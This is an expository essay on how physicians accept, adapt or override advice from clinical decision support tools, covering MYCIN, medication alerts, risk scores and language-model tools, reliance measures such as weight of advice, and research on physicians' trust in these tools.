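# When physicians accept or override algorithmic advice in uncertain and contested clinical decisions

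## The tools and the decisions they advise on

A decision support tool is software that gives a clinician a warning, a prediction or a recommendation about a particular patient. Researchers have built such software since the early 1970s, and many physicians now consult it every day. The physician still makes the decision, and can accept the advice, override it or adapt it to their own plan. This choice often matters little, because the question is routine and mistakes soon become apparent. It matters a great deal when the decision is precarious, meaning its consequences are grave and hard to reverse and the information behind it is uncertain. It also matters when the decision is controversial, meaning competent physicians disagree even when they have the same facts. Decisions about how to treat a complex case of sepsis or whether to switch off a ventilator can be both.

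### Four kinds of tool

The simplest kind of tool is the rule-based alert, which shows a prewritten message whenever a specified condition is met. For example, if a physician orders penicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, a warning appears before the order goes through. These alerts are usually part of the hospital's ordering software. *Clinical decision support system RHINA*, a paper about a tool for sinus disease, dates the importance of combining alerts with ordering software to *To Err Is Human*, a well-known American report on medical error.

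A risk score turns measurements into an estimate of how likely an event is. The Hypotension Prediction Index, for example, uses the pressure wave in an artery to estimate how likely a patient's blood pressure is to fall soon. The anaesthetist still has to choose between giving fluid, giving a drug and waiting. The index was one of the two products respondents named most often when Theilen, Kramer and colleagues (2026) asked which AI they had encountered at work, in *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals*.

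A treatment recommender proposes a specific treatment. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, applied some 600 if-then rules to a physician's answers to a long series of questions about a patient with a severe infection, then proposed antibiotics and doses. One rule, paraphrased from a simplified teaching version of the program, counts a rod-shaped, gram-negative organism in the blood of a badly burned patient as weak evidence (0.4, where 1 means certainty) for the bacterium *Pseudomonas*. Newer recommenders often learn from the records of past patients instead.

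The fourth kind of tool is the language model, which produces text in answer to a question in ordinary words. In OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, the physician can type in a whole case, with several illnesses and several candidate treatments. The product review *OpenEvidence* describes the response as a summary of the research with a linked list of references. A language model can do the work of the other three kinds, since a physician might ask the same model for a drug interaction, a prognosis and a dose.

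Some software falls just outside the definition, such as closed-loop ventilation, in which the machine adjusts its own settings. The physician decides once, by turning the mode on, and does not accept or override advice at each adjustment. About 68% of respondents to Theilen and colleagues' survey had encountered closed-loop ventilation.

### From MYCIN to daily use

*The iOSC3 System*, a paper about a later tool for cardiac patients, lists MYCIN among the first generation of clinical programs, with AAPHelp for acute abdominal pain and INTERNIST-I for internal medicine. MYCIN never entered routine practice, largely because it wasn't connected to any other system and a physician had to type in each fact about the patient. Electronic records and ordering removed much of that work, and alerts and risk scores could run on data the hospital already held. Language models are the most recent of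 these tools and have spread the fastest. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, OpenEvidence, one such tool, had 355 monthly active users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026.

Most US physicians in a recent survey used AI in their practice, but far fewer used it to assist with diagnosis. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that 72% had worked at least one AI application into their practice. The headline figure is 81% because it covers "any awareness or use" and includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. Several of the most common applications were for paperwork. For clinical questions, 39% of physicians used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, and only 17%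 used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

Later figures are higher. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, November 2026) reports a survey by Doximity, a professional network for physicians, in which more than half of respondents said they used AI daily. Use was moving from administrative tasks towards answering clinical questions, for example by searching the medical literature.

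The study that Harvard Medical School describes, published in *JAMA* in October 2026, analysed 270 million queries that 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners had put to OpenEvidence over two and a half years. It therefore does not rely on self-reports. Clinical decision making, especially treatment, accounted for 51.9% of the queries and diagnosis for 13.9%, and clinicians often asked about matters outside their own specialty. The queries are good evidence that clinicians seek advice on treatment, but they do not show what clinicians did with the answers.

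### Predicting an outcome and recommending an action

A risk score and a treatment recommender can use the same data about the same patient. A high risk score alone does not contain enough information to justify treatment, although people easily conclude from it that the patient should be treated.

Suppose two patients have sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Under usual care, the first has a 60% chance of dying and the second a 20% chance. A drug would lower these risks to 58% and 10%. A mortality score would rank the first patient higher, but the drug would reduce the second patient's risk by five times as many percentage points. To recommend the drug, a tool needs estimates of a patient's risk with and without it, and a forecast under usual care provides at most one of these.

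A model's predictions also depend on the care patients usually receive. If a hospital sends every pneumonia patient with asthma straight to intensive care, and nearly all of them recover, a model trained on its records will predict a low risk of death for asthmatic patients. That prediction is correct while the hospital keeps treating them this way, but using it to justify sending an asthmatic patient home could kill the patient.

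Even with good estimates of a treatment's effects, someone has to weigh its benefits against its harms. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has sepsis, *B* the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and *H* the harm of treating one who does not. Treatment is worthwhile on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or when *p* exceeds *H*/(*B* + *H*). If the benefit is nine times the harm, treatment is worthwhile at any probability above 10%. If it is four times the harm, the threshold is 20%. A patient with a 15% probability of sepsis would therefore get antibiotics under the first weighting but not the second. Whoever sets the threshold for an alert has already chosen a weighting, and the physician who sees the alert may not know this.

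*Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians* (Giebel, Raszke and colleagues, 2026) mentions tools that predict the onset of sepsis and tools that help tailor its treatment to the individual. Researchers can check the predictions against what later happened to the patients. To check the treatment advice, they need to know what would have happened under a different treatment, which no patient's record contains.

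### Three sources of difficulty

A decision can be hard because facts about the patient are missing, because there is no agreed reference standard for the best treatment, or because people want different things. A reference standard is the answer used to judge whether a decision was right, such as a biopsy result or an expert panel's rating.

An early test of MYCIN shows how much the first two difficulties can differ. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) used ten challenging cases of infectious meningitis, each with a written summary that stopped before treatment began. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for all ten cases, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then rated the hundred prescriptions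 without knowing that a computer had produced any of them.

In six of the ten cases the smear of spinal fluid had shown no organism, so the prescribers had to choose drugs without knowing which germ they were treating. The cause became known later, and in every case MYCIN, three of the five specialists and the physicians who had treated the patients had chosen drugs that would have worked against it.

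A physician can avoid missing a treatable germ by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs at once, as the treating physicians tended to do, but this causes more side effects. The only standard for whether a prescription was good was the opinion of the eight raters, who disagreed. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time and the specialists' 55.5% of the time on average. The lowest-rated specialist, at 42.5%, had not missed any treatable germs. In one case of meningococcal meningitis, four raters chose penicillin, as MYCIN had. The other four wanted chloramphenicol as well and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. MYCIN's total was only two ratings out of eighty higher than the best specialist's, and the study covered only ten cases. It is therefore weak evidence that the program was better than the people, but much stronger evidence that experts disagree when given the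 same facts.

People can disagree about values even when they have all the facts. Suppose everyone accepts that a woman on a ventilator after a stroke has a one in ten chance of living, and that if she lives she will not speak or walk again. One physician thinks the chance worth taking and another thinks it cruel, and her children may disagree in the same way. A laboratory result can supply a missing fact and a good trial can sometimes create a standard where there was none, but neither would resolve this disagreement. Physicians seem well aware that measurement has limits. In the survey by Giebel and colleagues, 87.3% of the German physicians agreed that objective values alone do not always suffice for a medical decision.

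The table applies this scheme to three decisions. Sepsis dosing here means choosing how much intravenous fluid to give and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Life-sustaining treatment is treatment that physicians expect the patient to die without, such as mechanical ventilation. Involuntary admission means keeping a person in a psychiatric hospital against their will.

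| Decision | Missing facts | No agreed standard | Conflict over values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis dosing | The germ; how heart and kidneys will respond | The chief difficulty: competent physicians choose different doses | Usually slight, since nearly everyone wants the patient to survive |
| Withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment | The chance of recovery; often the patient's own wishes | Death after withdrawal hides what would have happened otherwise | The chief difficulty: which kinds of survival are worth having |
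| Involuntary psychiatric admission | Whether the person will come to harm or do harm | Nobody sees how the same person would have fared at home | Liberty against safety, at least as large a difficulty as the missing facts |

Most real cases are both uncertain and contested. For an 88-year-old man with advanced dementia and septic shock, physicians must decide what doses to give and whether to treat the shock aggressively at all. This matters when studying how physicians handle advice, because a tool may address one difficulty while the disagreement comes from the other. A physician who keeps treating despite a bleak forecast may think the forecast is wrong, or she may accept it and think a 5% chance is enough to justify continuing.

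### How researchers gather the evidence

The cheapest method is the attitude survey, which shows what clinicians hope for and worry about. Its results are weak partly because of who replies. In 2023, Theilen and colleagues reached almost 39,000 people by email, also advertised the survey elsewhere, and received 510 complete answers. Giebel and colleagues had a response rate of 8.3%, and 92.1% of the physicians they analysed held senior posts. *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2025) surveyed 498 German physicians, 60.8% of them radiologists. It found more enthusiasm among those who knew AI tools well, but a survey at a single point in time cannot show whether familiarity makes physicians enthusiastic or enthusiasm leads them to seek out the tools.

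The larger weakness is that people's opinions about a tool are a poor guide to how they will use it. In the survey by Theilen and colleagues, 94.7% of respondents were willing to use AI decision support, but only 36.8% regularly encountered AI in their daily work. 68.4% also said they would refuse a tool if they could not understand how it worked. They might, but testing this would require observing them with such a tool.

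In a vignette study, physicians make decisions about patients, usually fictional, whom the researchers describe to them. The researchers control all the information physicians receive about the case. They can give half the physicians sound advice and the other half bad advice on the same case, which no hospital would let them do with real patients. If they assign the advice at random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce comes from the advice. But the setting is artificial, because the physician cannot examine anyone, has no other patients waiting, and knows that nobody will die. The prescribers in the MYCIN evaluation also worked from written summaries, with unlimited time and any textbook they liked.

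Physical simulation restores some of the pressure. The physician works in a mock intensive care room with a mannequin for a patient, live monitors and perhaps an actor as the nurse, while researchers record where she looks, how long she hesitates and whom she consults. Participants know they are being watched, however, and each session needs a room and several staff for one participant or team, so studies use small samples and few scenarios.

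A randomised trial in clinical practice assigns patients, physicians or whole wards by lot to care with or without the tool. Assigning whole wards reduces the risk that a physician will apply something learned from the tool to a patient in the comparison group. Trials give the best evidence on whether patients do better, but such evidence is scarce for language models. Spichak, reporting for the medical publisher JMIR on a dispute over whether general models outperform OpenEvidence on benchmarks, found a lack of independent evaluations and of real-world data on patient outcomes. A trial also measures the combined effect of the tool and the physicians' response to it, so if patients fare no better, the outcome figures alone cannot show whether the advice was poor or physicians ignored good advice.

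## What counts as accepting or overriding advice

Finding out whether physicians ignored a tool's advice requires counting how often they accepted it, and that count depends a good deal on what qualifies as accepting it.

### Agreement and acceptance

Agreement is the easiest thing to count. It means that the physician's final decision matches the advice. Acceptance is narrower, because it also requires that she would have decided differently without the advice. If a tool recommends an antibiotic she was about to prescribe anyway, she agrees with the tool but has not accepted its advice.

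Clinicians' decisions can often match a tool's recommendations even when the tool had no influence on them, so agreement alone does not show that clinicians accepted its advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared a tool's recommendations with hospital records of the past treatment of 6,928 patients with probable sepsis. The recommendations matched the clinicians' vasopressor decisions 90.5% of the time, although those clinicians had never seen the tool.

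A physician overrides advice when she sees it and decides against it. She adapts it when she uses it in part, for example by giving a smaller dose than the tool advised or by waiting an hour first, as some physicians in a later experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues appear to have done. Reliance is the broadest of these terms and covers any case in which the tool's output shapes what she does. She may rely on a tool she distrusts, for example when no colleague is available to ask.

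*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that the final decision follows the advice, given that the advice differs from the person's first choice. Suppose a physician and a tool independently choose the same treatment for 70 of 100 patients, and she switches to the tool's choice for 6 of the other 30. Her agreement rate is 76%, but her reliance is 6 out of 30, or 20%. Reliance is undefined for the 70 patients on whom they agreed from the start, because nobody can tell from the decision whether the advice affected it.

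Measuring acceptance therefore requires some knowledge of what the physician would have done without the tool. Most researchers ask for a decision, show the advice and then ask again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found this procedure in 20. But a person who has just committed to an answer may be slow to abandon it, and physicians on a ward rarely write down a first answer. Researchers can instead compare physicians who see the advice with others who don't. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians chose the tool's recommended plan in 8.0% of decisions without seeing it and in 26.8% after seeing it. The difference of 18.8 percentage points is a fair estimate of the tool's effect on the group, but it doesn't show which physicians changed their minds.

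### Weight of advice

When the decision is a quantity, researchers can measure how far a physician moved towards the advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final choice − first choice) / (advice − first choice)

Suppose a physician plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, the tool advises 200, and she gives 150. The weight is (150 − 100)/(200 − 100), or 0.5, because she moved halfway from her plan to the advice. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 100 and 1 if she had gone to 200.

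The formula sometimes gives a misleading result or none at all. If her first choice is already 200, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the tool advises 110 and she ends at 120, the weight is 2, although she has changed the dose very little. If the advice of 200 alarms her and she drops to 80, the weight is −0.2. Researchers commonly replace values above 1 with 1 and negative values with 0, which gives a physician who moved away from the advice the same score as one who ignored it. The measure is also useless for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to intubate. A high weight does not indicate good care, since the best weight is 0 if 200 ml an hour would send this patient into heart failure.

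Psychologists often treat a weight below 0.5 as a sign that someone has underused advice, because when two people are equally good at estimating something, the average of their estimates tends to be more accurate than either one. This benchmark does not apply when a tool is much better or much worse than the physician. In the earliest experiments, in which people estimated the number of infected cattle in Britain, the weight was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3.

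Physicians have given a cancer risk score considerably more weight than that. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) asked 157 British general practitioners (GPs) to estimate the chance that each of 20 fictional patients had colorectal cancer. The GPs then saw the estimate from QCancer, a validated risk score, and could revise their own. Those who wanted to keep their first estimate had to retype it, so that nobody would leave it unchanged out of laziness. The mean weight of advice was 0.54.

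That average describes few of the actual responses. The GP kept her own figure in 29% of them, adopted the algorithm's figure in 27%, and gave the advice a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 in only 12%. The same problem would arise with the fluid dose. If half of a group of physicians gave 100 ml and the other half gave 200 ml, their mean weight would be 0.5, the same as if all of them had given 150 ml.

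The weight also depends on where people think the advice comes from. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, asked 283 palliative care clinicians, about half of them doctors, to estimate whether patients with advanced cancer would survive two more weeks. Everyone received the same advice from a prognostic algorithm. Clinicians who knew its source gave it a mean weight of 0.44, and those who believed it came from a colleague gave it 0.31. This difference does not establish that clinicians prefer algorithms to people, because the doctors in the colleague group believed that a nurse had advised them, and the researchers told the algorithm group about a study in which the tool had been as accurate as a doctor or nurse.

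Advice can also make a physician more confident in her decision without changing it. In the study by Pálfi and colleagues, GPs gave a range around each estimate, and in 41% of responses they narrowed it after seeing the algorithm's figure. The closer that figure was to their own, the more their confidence grew. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, Samhammer, Roller and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 physicians who had tried a tool for predicting complications after kidney transplants. Some valued it as confirmation, and some worried that a physician might feel confirmed too quickly. They had some reason to worry, because when physicians used the tool, their predictions moved closer to its output without becoming more accurate.

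### Right and wrong advice, followed and refused

Researchers need a reference standard to judge whether a physician was right to follow the tool, because agreement and the weight of advice don't measure this. Suppose a tool advises on whether to start antibiotics for 100 patients, and a laboratory result later shows which patients needed them. The numbers below are invented.

| | Physician followed the advice | Physician refused the advice | Total |
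| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice was right | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Advice was wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The physician made 68 correct decisions, 60 by following right advice and 8 by refusing wrong advice. She would have made 80 if she had followed the tool every time. A colleague also followed the advice 72 times, but it was right 70 of those times and wrong only twice. He made 88 correct decisions, and his patients fared much better than hers even though their agreement rates were identical.

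In the simplest terminology, the 12 cases in which she followed wrong advice are over-reliance, and the 20 in which she rejected correct advice are under-reliance. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence that it is wrong, can cause over-reliance. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, can cause under-reliance. But the table alone cannot show that either tendency affected her decisions, because it does not record what she would have decided without the tool.

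Suppose the researchers had asked the physician for her own answer before showing her the advice. She had already reached the same answer for 50 of the 80 patients for whom the advice was right, and she switched to it for 10 of the other 30. She had already made the same mistake for 6 of the 20 patients for whom the advice was wrong. Her answers for the other 14 were correct, but she kept only 8 of them and switched to the advice for 6. So 72 of her decisions matched the advice, but only 16 were acceptances, of which 10 helped the patient and 6 did harm. She would have been right 64 times without the tool and was right 68 times with it.

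*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term over-reliance only for cases like the last 6, where someone abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. By that definition, her over-reliance is half of what the table suggests. Both ways of counting are common. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that judged only whether people followed right and wrong advice, and ten that also considered the first decision, so "over-reliance" can mean different things in different papers. In 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed, the participants were novices such as crowd workers, and measures developed for them may not suit physicians.

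Guo and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that following advice can be sensible even when it turns out badly. If a tool is right in nine out of ten disagreements with a physician, and nothing about the patient shows which one it has wrong, she should follow it every time, even though the table will classify the tenth case as her mistake. They propose separating two sources of loss: following the tool too often or too rarely overall, and following it in the wrong cases.

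In the invented example, the physician and the tool disagreed 44 times. The tool was right in 30 of those cases and her own answer was right in the other 14. She followed the tool in 16 of the 44 and ended up right in 18. If all 16 had been cases where the tool was right, she would have been right in those and in the 14 where her own answer was correct, for a total of 30. So 12 of her 26 errors came from following the tool in the wrong cases, and the other 14 came from following it too seldom. This assumes that someone with the same information could always have told good advice from bad, which is generous. Publishing the tool's accuracy might persuade her to follow it more often, but it would not help her much to tell which patients it was wrong about.

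A controversial decision may have no reference standard, and without one nobody can say which row of the table a piece of advice belongs in.

### Why physicians override most medication alerts

Researchers have studied medication alert overrides extensively, partly because hospital software logs them. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies from 2019 or earlier and found that physicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

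Physicians can have a high override rate without distrusting the software. If 90 of 100 alerts are false and a physician overrides exactly those 90, she has responded correctly to every alert. But a physician who dismisses 90 of the alerts without reading them has the same override rate, and on average she would dismiss 81 of the false alerts and 9 of the 10 real ones.

Reviewers therefore go back to patients' charts and judge whether each override was appropriate. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% and varied with the type of alert. For drug allergies, it was 63.4% to 100%, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. For interactions between drugs, it was 0% to 95%. Reviewers of the same charts usually agreed, but they relied partly on the reasons physicians had entered. "Will monitor" was among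 the most common reasons, and Poly and colleagues point out that there was no confirmation that the monitoring took place.

Even an accurate rate of appropriate overrides can mislead. A physician who overrode all 100 alerts in the example above would have done so appropriately 90 times, but would have missed all 10 real warnings. How physicians respond to correct alerts matters most, and a study in a Seoul emergency department lets us examine this. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) examined 382 alerts and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant.

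| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Undecidable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant alert | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Overall, 92.4% of the physicians' responses were appropriate, but they overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. The sample came from 20 medications whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the share of irrelevant alerts may be lower elsewhere. The reviewers' agreement on the physicians' responses was only fair. Even with these limitations, it is hard to see the 92.4% as evidence that the alerts were working.

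Park and colleagues found an override rate of 92.9%, whereas an earlier study at the same hospital found 61.9%. The earlier study used computer logs and counted an alert as accepted if the physician withdrew the order. Park and colleagues read the records and found that many physicians had later prescribed the same thing, which they counted as an override if it happened within 48 hours. The different sample and a change in the alert database may also explain some of the difference. The alerts in Park's study were passive lines of text that required no response, so some physicians who were counted as overriding them may never have noticed them.

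Logs can also record advice as overridden when physicians adapted it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", at 33%, followed by "will adjust the dose as recommended", at 27.1%. If those physicians did what they wrote, they kept the drug but followed the rest of the advice in about 60% of the overrides.

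The overrides may still be harmful. One intensive care study in the review by Poly and colleagues found 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The patients may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large.

The usual explanation for overrides of real warnings is alert fatigue, in which physicians see so many irrelevant alerts that they come to dismiss them all. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes overriding as a habit that physicians form with false alerts and then extend to true ones. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. This fits the explanation, but a patient who sets off many alerts may also set off more false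 ones, in which case physicians would be right to accept fewer.

The Seoul data suggest more directly that physicians may not have been weighing each alert. If they had been, the alerts they heeded should have been relevant more often than the ones they overrode. According to the computer logs, 7.7% of the heeded alerts and 7% of the overridden ones were relevant, which is practically no difference.

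### Stated attitudes, behaviour and disuse

Surveys of what people think of algorithmic advice give a rather different picture from experiments. In October 2019, McLennan, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, asked new medical students in Munich what should happen when a physician and a well-tested, accurate algorithm disagree about treatment. Of the 833 who answered, 82.5% agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. The response rate was 91.9%, so this is a reliable account of what those students believed. But their median age was 19, and most did not feel well informed about medical AI. Their answers also describe what they thought should happen, which may not match what they would do when treating a patient.

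Practising physicians describe themselves in similar terms. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with German trainees in general practice, participants typically said that they formed their own view first and then used a language model to check it. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one of them said. This may well be true, but it is hard to judge by introspection. Pálfi and colleagues mention an earlier study in which experienced GPs claimed to ignore a cancer risk algorithm when it conflicted with their own judgement. In Pálfi and colleagues' own experiment, GPs changed their estimates by more percentage points when the algorithm's figure was further from theirs. The two studies involved different GPs, so they don't show that any GP contradicted themselves, but the earlier group's claim does not fit how the later group behaved.

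Attitudes predict behaviour to some extent. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system also agreed with its advice more often, but their reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement.

Physicians can also leave a tool unopened. This does not count as an override, because they never see the advice, and a study that counts only responses to advice will miss it. If physicians open a tool for 30% of their patients and accept its advice for 80% of those, the tool changes decisions for at most 24% of all their patients.

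*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a decision support tool built on several language models. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units over four weeks, and only one unit had the tool. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% during the study. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units.

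The odds that a physician would open the tool also fell by 28% with each additional hour of a shift. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the odds fell at that rate, a physician who opened the tool for half of her patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 21% four hours later.

Yesil attributes this to fatigue, which is plausible, but a growing queue of patients or a habit of using the tool mainly when first assessing someone could produce the same pattern. The decline over the four weeks needs a separate explanation, perhaps that the novelty wore off. Physicians did not stop using the tool altogether, and the odds that they would use it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. They may have kept opening it where they expected it to be worth the time.

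## How trust forms, and what explanations do to it

How much a physician trusts a tool partly determines whether she opens it and what she does with its advice. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the tool, whereas reliance is behavior. She may rely on a tool she distrusts, or trust a tool and still set its advice aside, for example because the patient has refused the treatment.

A tool is trustworthy to the extent that it does well what physicians depend on it to do, whether or not they trust it. A physician's trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the tool's reliability on the case at hand. Suppose a dosing tool is right for 76 of 80 patients with healthy kidneys and for 11 of 20 with kidney failure, while a physician working alone is right for three quarters of each group. The tool is right for 87 of the 100 patients and she is right for 75, so she would do better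 always following it than never following it. But if she followed it only for patients with healthy kidneys and used her own judgement for the rest, she would be right for 76 + 15 = 91, which she could not know from the tool's overall accuracy of 87%.

### What trust rests on

Many later researchers start from John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which defines trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Lee and See argue that trust rests on information about a tool's performance (what it does and how well), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). A physician might distrust a sepsis alert because it missed two patients last week, because she has learned that it counts an order for a blood culture as a sign of sepsis and so mostly warns her about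 patients she already suspects, or because she believes its makers designed it to help with billing.

Physicians can learn from a tool's track record how often it fails. Explanations are meant to help them understand how it works, which may let them predict when it will fail.

Lee and See also separate the level of trust from its resolution, meaning how finely it distinguishes between a tool's better and worse performance. A physician who trusts the dosing tool at 87% for every patient has the right level of trust but no resolution. The right level can also change when a supplier updates the software or a hospital starts to admit different patients. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to form their trust sensibly at the start and recalibrate it when a system's performance fluctuates or conflicts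 with other sources.

### Trusting a machine and relying on one

Some philosophers deny that a physician can trust software at all. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trust from mere reliance: people are disappointed when something they rely on fails them, but may feel betrayed when someone they trust does. Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in, they would have been late but not betrayed, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. Joshua Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020), argues that physicians can rely on software but cannot trust it, because it has no goodwill towards the patient and no commitments to honour or break.

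C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) argues that people trust objects all the time, and that to trust something is to stop asking whether it is reliable, as a climber does with a rope. A physician who reads a potassium result without wondering about the analyser trusts the analyser in this sense. This account seems closer to how hospitals work, because nobody could practise medicine while checking every instrument. It also shows why trust is risky, since a physician who has stopped questioning a tool is less likely to notice when it fails for a particular patient.

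The dispute is partly about what "trust" means. Both sides can agree that physicians come to depend on tools without checking them, and that a tool cannot feel guilty. The willingness to depend is enough for studying behaviour. But the word's ambiguity makes surveys hard to interpret, because a physician who says she distrusts a tool may mean that the software makes mistakes or that she is suspicious of the company selling it. Better accuracy would help only with the first concern.

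### Experience, stakes and information

In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving physicians more information about a tool affects their trust in it. They surveyed 420 American physicians in family and internal medicine between May 2023 and January 2024. The physicians read about a 33-year-old woman and a fictional tool called MedAssist. The researchers randomly varied whether the woman had symptoms of depression, which might call for an antidepressant, or of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which might call for referral to a specialist. They also randomly varied whether MedAssist recommended treatment.

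Some physicians read five sentences about the tool and others read ten. The extra sentences covered where the developers had built and trained it, what data they had used, and its AUC, a standard measure of how well a tool separates patients who have a condition from those who don't. Physicians who received this information reported more confidence in their own decision, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. The information also had no significant effect on how effective physicians thought the tool was.

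Five sentences of this kind might do little because an AUC describes performance across many patients and does not show whether MedAssist is right about this woman. The physicians also never saw the tool succeed or fail, so the trial cannot show how a track record would have affected their trust.

The type of decision did seem to matter. Physicians in the prescribing scenario rated their trust in MedAssist to give consistent recommendations about 0.2 points lower, on a five-point scale, than those in the other scenario. They also saw less benefit in the tool relative to its risks and reported relying more on their own examination. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the greater risk of prescribing, which is plausible. However, the scenarios differed in illness as well as action, so the physicians may have thought software worse at assessing depression than ADHD. The differences are also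 small, and they come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of comparisons.

The researchers counted physicians as having prior exposure to AI if they had used it in research or practice, or felt able to explain at least partly how it works. These physicians agreed more strongly that MedAssist had increased their confidence, improved the care they gave and contributed to their decision. But they did not trust it more, feel more comfortable with it or express more willingness to use it in practice. Kim and colleagues conclude that medical education should include training in AI. This may be a good idea, but the trial provides little support for it, because physicians who already liked AI may have sought it out. The patient was also fictional, so the physicians' reports of better care were only impressions.

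About 4% of the 10,000 physicians in the original sample took part, and only 19% of those had used AI in clinical practice. AI had become much more common in medical practice by the AMA's early 2026 survey, so comparing exposed and unexposed physicians might give quite different results now.

### Whether the adviser is human

Researchers often assume that physicians hold advice from a machine to a different standard from advice from a person, and the palliative care clinicians studied by Bruun and colleagues did give more weight to a survival estimate when they knew that it came from an algorithm. More recently, physicians appear to have treated the two sources alike. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report from October, describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly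 as advice from a human specialist, and adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed had written them.

The kind of advice may explain the difference between these results. Someone who receives only an estimate has little to judge it by except its source. A consultation normally gives reasons and a plan, which an experienced internist can assess, so the label may matter less. If that is right, physicians will still care about the source when a tool gives them only a number.

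The October finding is about written advice. In a hospital, a physician can call the specialist and ask whether he has noticed the patient's kidney function, and she may trust him partly because she expects him to be accountable for his advice.

### Colleagues and institutions

Physicians also rely on others to judge which tools are safe. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, 2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts tended to emphasise technical characteristics and performance metrics, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use a tool in their existing work and what to do with its output. This may help explain the Stanford result, since the extra sentences about MedAssist gave the kind of information that mattered to the Dutch experts but not to the clinicians.

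The interviews also suggest that clinicians largely rely on institutions to judge whether a tool is trustworthy. A physician may assume that her hospital would not have bought an unsafe tool. This is reasonable, because she cannot validate all the software she uses, but it makes her trust only as reliable as the hospital's testing. It also gives her no basis for adjusting her trust to the case at hand, because the hospital's approval is the same for every patient. The clinicians had limited legal and organisational support for dealing with a tool's errors, which suggests that they were relying on institutions that had not prepared for such errors. With only sixteen interviews, the study can identify this pattern but cannot show how common it is.

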